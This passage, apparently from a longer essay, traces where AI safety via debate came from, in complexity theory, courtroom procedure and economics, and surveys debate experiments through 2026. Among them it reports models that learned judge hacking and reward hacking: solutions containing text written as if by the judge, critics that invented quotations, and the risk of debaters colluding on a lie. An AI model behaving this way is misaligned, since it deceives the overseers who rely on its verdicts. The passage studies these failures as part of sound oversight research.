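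The code makes the older format hard to use with people, because no human judge could make sense of a few bits of encoded text. A computer could do the decoding, but the PCP theorem has the same problem with black boxes as IP = PSPACE. The strongest of the older results is therefore hard to apply to human judgment, while the simple game from the 1970s is easy to apply.

Letting debaters choose a side also matters, because it means that neither has to lie in the 2018 game, whereas one player in the older model has to argue for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will end up giving the same true answer.

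Condon and colleagues wanted to know which problems are hard to solve even approximately, not how to supervise anything. In one of their examples, two players take turns setting the variables in a list of conditions, and one of them tries to satisfy as many conditions as possible. They proved that estimating how many that player can guarantee, within a certain constant factor, is as hard as finding the exact number. In another example, a candidate wants to give the speech that will win the most votes. If the voters are simple machines, the candidate cannot even approximate the maximum number of votes without a "political consultant" who has the full power of PSPACE.

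A competent reader of the 1995 paper would have known about the two debaters, the weak judge and the theorem. But the paper doesn't suggest training a system by making it play the game, and without that step the game is not an alignment proposal. By the four criteria used earlier, the guarantee and the game at the center of the mechanism are old, but the problem is different.

### The route through amplification

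Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", an earlier proposal by Christiano. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions. An AI system answers those, the person combines the answers, and the system trains on the result. The subquestions have their own subquestions, so amplification also explores a tree. The paper matches each proposal to a standard description of PSPACE, with amplification corresponding to recursion of polynomial depth and debate to games of polynomial length.

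Irving told the story in more detail in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He had been thinking about amplification and talking to Christiano, and he worried that breaking questions down would be too inefficient to compete with less safe methods. He had also been considering a system that explains its answers. But people might not understand the explanations, so another module would have to explain those, and so on without end, which felt to him like "ridiculous epicycles".

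AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, changed Irving's mind. It learned by playing against itself, searching a tree of possible moves during training. Irving realized that if one module looked for flaws in an answer and the next looked for flaws in those criticisms, the endless series of explanations would become a two-player game, which machine learning was already good at.

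He saw another advantage of debate over amplification. If a hiring panel is biased against applicants with black-sounding names and nobody on it thinks to ask about this, breaking the decision into subquestions won't help, because the people choosing the subquestions won't think to ask either. But a debater could bring it up. Debates can also be shallower. If the judge can compare any two vacation destinations, two turns are enough to find the best of a thousand. Amplification would need about ten levels of subquestions, because each level can only halve the list.

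Irving does not mention complexity theory in his account of how he got the idea, and the paper's references are consistent with this. Irving and colleagues released the paper in May 2018 and later revised it. The revised version, which cites a paper from October 2018, takes the PSPACE result from Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*. It cites nothing by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, nothing on interactive proofs, and none of the papers on competing provers or debate systems.

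They may still have known of this work. Irving has a doctorate in computer science, and his slides show that he knew about IP = PSPACE by April 2019, though not whether he knew about it when he thought of debate. Citing a textbook is also normal for a result this familiar. It is a good example of Merton's obliteration by incorporation, since people who study PSPACE from Sipser learn that it is the class of two-player games, usually without reading the papers that established this.

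Irving and colleagues most likely got the theorem from a textbook. They probably rediscovered the arrangement of two debaters before a weak judge, by way of amplification and Go. The evidence for this is one author's recollection about a year later and some missing citations, so it is far from conclusive.

### Later papers and the older theory

Later work by Irving and others emphasizes the connection to interactive proofs more. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented debate as an example of a natural correspondence between training methods and interactive proofs. Someone who started with that paper could easily assume that the idea of debate came from interactive proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credited the model of two competing provers to a 1997 paper by Feige and Joe Kilian, although Feige had worked on a version of it in 1988, and Condon and colleagues had published another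 version between those years.

Three years later, a paper partly by the same people took up almost exactly the busy voter's question. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how few bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly, which it says previous work had not done. In its method, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made, and Bob points to one step he says is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates, the judge reads $\log_2 s$ bits to find out which gate Bob means and three more to check it. That comes to about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a trillion.

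Their main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are essentially those in PSPACE. (The exact class also allows the judge some fixed advice for each question length.) Condon and colleagues needed only a constant number of bits, but under different rules. Their 1995 verifier tosses coins, may occasionally be wrong, and can read the whole question without adding to the count. The 2026 judge must always be right without tossing coins, and each bit of the question it reads is counted. Counted this way, a judge needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits for any question in which every bit matters, and tossing coins would hardly help.

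The 2026 paper therefore gave a new answer to an old question, using a method much simpler than error-correcting codes. None of its seven references is to Condon and colleagues. One of its authors, Mario Szegedy, had proved the PCP theorem in 1992 with Carsten Lund and three others. Lund was also one of the four inventors of the busy voter.

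## How much of AI safety via debate comes from courtroom procedure?

An adversarial trial resembles AI safety via debate more obviously than an interactive proof does, since it has opposing advocates and a judge who knows less about the case than they do. The parties gather and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge investigates. Lawyers usually call English and American courts adversarial and continental European ones inquisitorial, but Diamond and Zeisel point out that opposing lawyers contest cases in Europe too. The main difference is that European judges ask most of the questions.

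Supporters of adversarial procedure claim that a contest is the best way to reach the truth. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) quotes a legal theorist who argued that if each side has a skilled advocate, someone will probably uncover every relevant fact.

Irving and colleagues say little about courts. They call debates between people, particularly legal arguments, "a useful analogy", because experts in court explain technical matters to judges and jurors who know nothing about the field. They add that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help people design debates for AI. They cite no legal works, and for competitive debating they cite an episode of the radio show Radiolab.

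They spend more time on the differences. A lawyer has to argue for the client, but an AI debater chooses its own answer and may agree with its opponent. Refuting one of the opponent's points is also enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues need this rule because a short debate can examine only the most contentious point, but they worry that judges will find it unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. The rule also works poorly for cases built from many small clues, as legal cases often are. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

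### The economics of advocates

Economists have studied when a decision maker should listen to people who want to win. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can hide information but cannot forge it. A car dealer, for example, might be able to withhold an inspection report but not alter it. A shrewd buyer assumes that a withheld report is bad, so any dealer with a decent report will show it, and the buyer needs to hear from only one interested party. A naive buyer doesn't make this inference, but might still learn about the car's defects from a rival dealer. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can inform a naive decision maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that competition alone is not generally enough.

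This is encouraging for debate, which has a weak judge and debaters with completely opposed interests. But AI debaters can make things up. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small parts of a long document or a large image, and note that this works only if the debaters cannot lie about what they show. The economists' result therefore applies to quotations that the judge can check, but not to the arguments that debaters build on them.

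In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) found the adversarial procedure strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even if an arbitrator who investigates alone is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator draw inferences when a party presents no evidence.

In a simplified example, a company and a customer disagree about who caused a fault, and each is equally likely to be right. If the company is right, it can prove it 90% of the time, but a customer who is right can prove it only 30% of the time. When neither offers proof, the customer is right seven times out of eight, so the arbitrator should rule against the company. The arbitrator will then be wrong in only 5% of all disputes. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, whoever is right,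 has to guess in the remaining cases and will be wrong in 20% of all disputes. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) tested Shin's theory in the laboratory for cases where, as here, the decisive facts never come out.

In the example, the benefit disappears if both parties have a 60% chance of proving a true claim. AI debaters are usually copies of one model, so neither should be better informed. The burden of proof can still matter, because some claims are easier to prove than others. Either copy can show that a program has a bug by pointing to the faulty line, but no single line proves that a program has no bugs.

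*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different reason for using two advocates, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains and extends. Suppose a city is deciding whether to widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. It can't tell how hard a researcher works, so it pays according to the decision. A researcher who has found a reason to widen the road then has no incentive to look for a reason to narrow it, because the two would cancel out and the road would stay as it is. If the city also pays when nothing changes, it rewards a researcher who does nothing.

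Using two advocates solves this problem. Suppose each investigation costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of finding evidence. An advocate who investigates wins outright only by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens a quarter of the time, so a $4,000 fee for winning just covers the cost.

AI developers, too, can reward a verdict more easily than they can reward a thorough search. They don't need to save on fees, because a reward in training is only a number, but a single AI rewarded for getting a verdict would have the same reason to stop looking for evidence against that verdict. But competition also creates bad incentives. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, which usually makes the final score worse but offers some chance of winning. A losing debater might likewise gamble on a misleading argument.

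### Law students with facts to buy

Lind and colleagues tested whether partisan attorneys investigate more thoroughly. They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case about whether a man who stabbed his friend in a tavern had used justified force. The students bought facts about the case with points, which they believed would affect their pay, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half had to advance one party's interests, and the other half had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also varied the other attorney's supposed role and the share of the facts that favored each student's side. (For two neutral attorneys, the "side" was an arbitrary label.)

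| Share of facts favoring the attorney's side | Facts bought by a partisan facing a partisan | Facts bought by a neutral attorney facing another |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral attorneys only when the facts were against them. This makes the investigation more thorough, but it can also distort what the judge hears. If two partisans buy the average numbers of facts in the table and pass on only those that help them, the side that 25% of the facts favor will present about 7 and its opponent about 13. The weaker side will then seem to have 35% of the evidence.

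The students did pass on mostly facts that helped them. On an index from 0 (the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (the greatest possible slant), partisans averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against another partisan. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that a partisan expects a partisan opponent to reveal damaging facts, and so reveals some of them first, as defense attorneys do when they ask their own clients about a criminal record. An AI debater would have the same incentive to reveal damaging facts before its opponent does.

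Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real attorneys would work harder on weak cases, because an attorney with many clients might put more effort into the cases that look winnable. This objection doesn't apply to AI debaters, which play each debate as a separate game.

The neutral attorneys all averaged below 0.15 on the index, so the students whom the experimenters told to be impartial largely were. A court with attorneys like these would have less need for a contest. AI safety via debate is for situations where nobody can count on an AI system to be impartial when told to.

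An earlier experiment, published by Thibaut, Walker and Lind in 1972, is even more relevant to AI debate. They first biased half of their subjects by reading them a series of cases in which the action at issue was usually unlawful. All the subjects then judged a new case after hearing 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting that the action was lawful and half that it was unlawful. Some heard all the facts from one presenter, and others heard each side's facts from a different presenter. According to Diamond and Zeisel, the initial bias affected verdicts less when there were two presenters, perhaps because people expect advocates to be biased and so discount what they say. The side that spoke last also had more influence.

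Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear. They proposed choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased and measuring whether adding steps to a debate changes the bias. Thibaut and colleagues had done something close to this in 1972, though the 2018 paper does not mention their experiment. But the presenters in 1972 did not answer each other, so the experiment cannot show whether refutation reduces bias, as debate needs it to.

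Diamond and Zeisel objected most strongly to the comparison with European courts. They thought the inquisitorial procedure in these laboratory studies was sometimes a parody of the real one, and that the best procedure might lie between the adversarial and inquisitorial extremes. The studies are therefore weak evidence that American courts are better than European ones. The objection matters less for AI, because developers could use a single adviser instead of two debaters.

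### When winning pays better than truth

Critics commonly complain that trials reward winning over finding the truth. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, cites a description of how an American litigant can exploit the rules by consulting a dozen experts, retaining the five most promising and calling only the most favorable one to testify. If both sides find a favorable expert, the judge may learn nothing from the conflicting testimony. Kim proved that, for the same amount of expert advice, a judge decides more accurately with court-appointed experts. But there is a range of costs at which litigants will pay for an expert and a court will not, because the court has to consider that imperfect advice might lead it to the wrong decision.

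Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treated adversarial and inquisitorial procedures as ways of estimating an unknown quantity. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favorable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court averages the evidence it collects. They found that neither method is always better. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, add that a party's wealth limits how much it can investigate, which can lead to large inequalities.

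Unequal wealth is the easiest of these problems to avoid with AI. Developers can use the same model for both debaters and give them equal computing power, although speaking first or last may still give one an advantage. Selective presentation is harder to avoid, because a debater wins by persuading the judge. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the debaters could then collude by telling the same lie. The standard objection to trials therefore also applies to debate, and the reply is much the same, that an opponent will expose whatever is misleading.

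### Cross-examination

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested that reply in debates between people, mostly using questions from a book of short but tricky physics problems. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that the dishonest debaters often avoided questions and steered the discussion away from the weak points in their arguments.

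Making the debaters focus on one claim at a time exposed another problem. In one debate, an iceberg containing an air bubble floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't cause a spill. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

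To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which does not know what either side has said since. If the copy says it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the last step of the argument. If it says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. Kim's litigants choose among experts in much the same way, but here choosing is useful because it exposes inconsistency.

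In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. When Alice and Bob dispute a long computation and the machine's memory is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe the memory vaguely at each midpoint and change her meaning later. But if Bob can question isolated copies of Alice about any single bit, she needs a consistent answer for every bit from the beginning, even though nobody writes them all down. Barnes and colleagues say this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

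Barnes and colleagues credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss for the idea and do not mention courts. The name comes from the law, but the method is more like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Complexity theorists had also used this method, and by about 1990 they had shown that a weak verifier can handle every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate.

Lawyers do something similar when they confront a witness with an earlier deposition, but they can quote only answers to questions someone asked at the time. Unlike a witness, an AI debater can be copied, so its opponent can wait until a question becomes important and then ask what the debater would have said about it earlier.

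People can only approximate the method. In one version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then returns, sees only the debate up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner tries to tell the two answers apart, and Alice's team wins if he guesses correctly. A commenter noticed that a team expecting to lose should always make this challenge, because a blind guess will be right half the time.

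Cross-examination doesn't help when the honest debater can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. Elizabeth Barnes once argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that the answer was "neither", since any other answer would allow a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue for a different answer, and as the honest debater she couldn't say what was wrong with that argument. The team's rules put the burden of proof on the critic, so an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it. In Shin's terms, the critic's silence is good evidence for the argument only if the critic would probably have found a flaw had there been one.

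### Borrowed or compared afterwards?

Irving and colleagues probably noticed debate's resemblance to a trial after they had the idea. Irving traced the idea to amplification and Go, and the 2018 paper discusses courts only as a reason for optimism about a game it has already defined. The rule that one refuted point decides the debate also makes sense for a game that follows a single path through a tree of arguments, but it would be a strange rule to copy from a trial. Courts may still have had some influence, since nearly everyone knows roughly how a trial works and wouldn't think to cite one.

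Legal procedure already had opposing advocates and a lay judge. The 2018 paper adds to this by letting the advocates choose their answers and training them by having them compete. But legal scholars and economists had already spent decades on questions that the paper leaves to future experiments, such as whether a contest can correct a biased judge.

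## What did AI safety via debate add?

Irving and colleagues proposed using each verdict as a reward to train the debaters, which would change how they argue in the next debate. Neither courts nor complexity theorists had used verdicts this way. Theorists assume that the players already play perfectly, and courts work with whatever skill their lawyers have.

The debaters can be copies of one model, so neither should be able to tell lies that the other is too weak to refute. Each copy also faces a stronger opponent as training goes on. But both copies might learn to be honest and then, for lack of practice, lose the ability to expose lies. A copy that started lying again could then win.

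Unlike the algorithm in the PSPACE theorem, the judge in AI debate makes mistakes. The judge can be a person or a model trained to predict a person's verdicts, an idea that Irving and colleagues took from earlier work on learning from human preferences. Jurors make mistakes too, but a lawyer sees relatively few verdicts. A debating model trained on many thousands can find a systematic error in the judge and exploit it, which researchers call judge hacking.

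### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models could not argue well enough in 2018 to test the proposal, so Irving and colleagues used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from six or four randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two players saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

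| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, if the liar can change its claim | After debate, if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The largest gains depend on the liar naming a digit at the start. If it doesn't commit to one, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and it can change its plan as pixels are revealed. Committing also leaves the judge with two digits to compare instead of ten, but the comparison with random pixels is still fair because the liar got to try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked.

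Before every move, each player simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, and neither was trained. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well, but not that training would make a model honest.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Their OpenAI team, which also introduced cross-examination, could not fix this problem.

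Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test that shows it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but to know which, he would have to find a factor, and no published method can do that for a well-chosen number of this size. If Alice keeps splitting the range Bob picks, and only one part contains a factor each time, Bob has to guess in every round. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

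In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is large and has few flaws, and neither debater knows where the flaws are.

The judge cannot rely on Bob's claim that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. An argument might have 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Alice puts the chance of an error in each step at one in a million. Bob puts it at one in a thousand, which would give the whole argument a 63% chance of containing an error. The judge checks a few steps and finds nothing wrong, as both debaters expected.

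Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be hard. They were more worried about physics, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying with a simple method. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

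Debaters with unlimited computing power would not have this problem. Bob would factor the number and choose the right range, and the PSPACE theorem assumes this kind of play. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in a class called MA, whose answers have proofs short enough to write out and check efficiently with the help of some coin tosses. MA is probably little or no larger than NP, and Alice can prove answers to NP problems with a single statement and no opponent, so debate loses almost all its extra power.

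The problem was already partly known. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be computationally intractable. Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people can create such situations in ordinary debates, in a way that looks much like honest argument.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob can check every step and point to a bad one, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

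The method also allows for disagreement among people. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. The system estimates that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If its opponent challenges that estimate, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

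This guarantee requires that small shifts in people's opinions do not change the final answer much. If shifting the raters' probabilities by some amount can shift the probability of the final answer by up to $K$ times as much, the number of judgments needed grows with $K^2$. Settling one challenge takes millions of judgments even if $K=1$, based on the constants in the published protocol, though constants in proofs like this are often far from the best possible.

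A more serious limitation is that someone has to be able to write the argument down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short for an AI system but impossibly long when broken into steps that people can judge. Similarly, human experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to produce, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check line by line. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are right.

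The theory again comes largely from interactive proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the idea of double efficiency from a 2015 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum about checking work delegated to an untrusted computer. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Rothblum had already studied delegation with competing provers in 2013. The 2023 debate paper does not cite that work, but its 2025 successor does.

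### Betting on where the flaw is

That successor, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), again follows one path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

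In a one-round example, Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, and a person checks the claim. She gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Since nine of the ten claims are true, she gains nothing on average. Bob can therefore avoid losing to an obfuscated argument, on average, by being honest about his uncertainty.

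A dishonest Bob could try to defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on all its parts. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the honest argument is stable. If each part has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so $\rho=4$. An argument with ten parts that must all hold has $\rho=10$, because a 10% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure.

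Stability also determines how much training the method needs. Training gets a useful signal after on the order of $\rho^d$ debates, where $d$ is the number of rounds. If Alice splits each claim into ten parts for four rounds, she ends up with 10,000 small claims. If all of them must hold, getting a useful signal takes about 10,000 debates, so debate saves nothing. If the argument is as robust as the one about the drug, it takes about 256 debates.

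When an argument is unstable, Alice can lose even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since Bob can still beat a false argument without much more computing power than Alice. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces him. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

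Much of the mathematics here is also borrowed. Bob's probabilities only need to be good enough that Alice cannot tell them from the truth. Cynthia Dwork and others introduced this standard in 2021 as outcome indistinguishability. The new part is using it to remove the advantage of an obfuscated argument.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the full prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they present the results as a failure of the incentives.

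### Stories the judge has not read

To test debate on questions in ordinary language, researchers needed debaters who knew more than the judge. As *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, they usually asked about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the software certified as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

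Early experiments with one or two turns of debate did not significantly help human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and longer exchanges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

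These results are weaker evidence than they look, because certified quotations give the judge facts that nobody can fake. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can inform even a naive buyer in a similar situation. Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton also tested debate on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

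None of these experiments trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training debaters this way made judges more accurate. An earlier attempt had failed to show a significant gain.

### Human and AI judges in 2025 and 2026

Irving and colleagues worried that debate might not change the minds of people who start out wrong, and recent studies have tested this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

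In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite for AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The AI judges in this table were assigned no beliefs, so their starting scores are not comparable with the human judges' score.

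| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human result is encouraging, but with only two answers to choose from, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody could safely train a powerful system on verdicts that unreliable. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

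Some of the disagreement about AI judges may be due to differences in how capable the judges are. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about code, logic and math, and found that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. In related work, they found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is reasonable, but it could be hard to check on the questions where people most need debate.

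### What happens when the debaters train

The best test so far of debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its only reward. The model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text written as if by the judge or an opponent, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

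In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge ruled. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. More importantly, the debate version's accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training the baseline.

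The critics, however, did not become honest. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critics to 150 words, which also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge, the critics routinely invented quotations.

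This may be partly because the critic, unlike both debaters in the 2018 proposal, could not choose its side. It was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was right. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction.

It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, debate against a critic that did not train was no better than the baseline, which suggests that both sides have to learn. But Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which improving the critic added little. That experiment selected the best of several arguments as a substitute for training.

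*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters could cause harm by disclosing information through the transcript that they should withhold. This is Lampson's confinement problem in a new setting, with the debate as the channel.

### Debate on the four counts

The problem that debate addresses is partly new. Courts already had to decide questions that a judge could not investigate alone, and computer scientists already checked the work of untrusted machines. But neither was trying to produce a machine that answers honestly when nobody is checking.

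"AI Safety via Debate" combined old parts in a new way. The game came from complexity theory, or at least existed there first, and self-play and learned judges came from machine learning. The new idea was to use a judge's verdict as a training signal for questions that have no answer key. The combination is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which the older games avoided because their players had unlimited computing power. Judge hacking is a more familiar problem. People have long complained that trials reward persuasion, and this gets worse when a debater can practice on the same judge thousands of times.

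The original guarantee restated a theorem from the 1970s. The guarantees from 2023 and 2025 are new, although they use existing tools, and they are more relevant to real systems because they apply to debaters with limited computing power. They still assume that human judgments are correct, or at least correct on average.

The newest parts of debate are its setting and evidence. Researchers in complexity theory and law had no reason to ask whether a language model would become more accurate by arguing with a copy of itself. So far, it can in mathematics, with a peak gain of about two percentage points, if there is a limit on how much the critic may say. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether this carries over to questions without checkable answers, the kind debate was meant for.

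## Which alignment proposals have no clear precursor?

Three proposals looked more original than those compared so far, which plainly resemble older ideas. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. Self-other overlap trains a model to process questions about other people the way it processes questions about itself.

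One earlier document containing the same mechanism is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but no number of failed searches can prove one. Let $a$ be the probability that a precursor exists, as judged before anyone looks, and $s$ the chance that a search would find it. After $n$ independent searches that find nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{a(1-s)^n}{a(1-s)^n+(1-a)}.$$

If the prior probability that a precursor exists is $a=0.8$, and each search has a probability $s=0.6$ of finding one that exists, three independent failed searches lower the probability of a precursor to 20%. It never reaches zero unless a search is certain to find any existing precursor. Searches are rarely independent, however. If all three use the new proposal's vocabulary, they may miss the same documents and provide no more evidence than one search, which leaves the probability at 62%.

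### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

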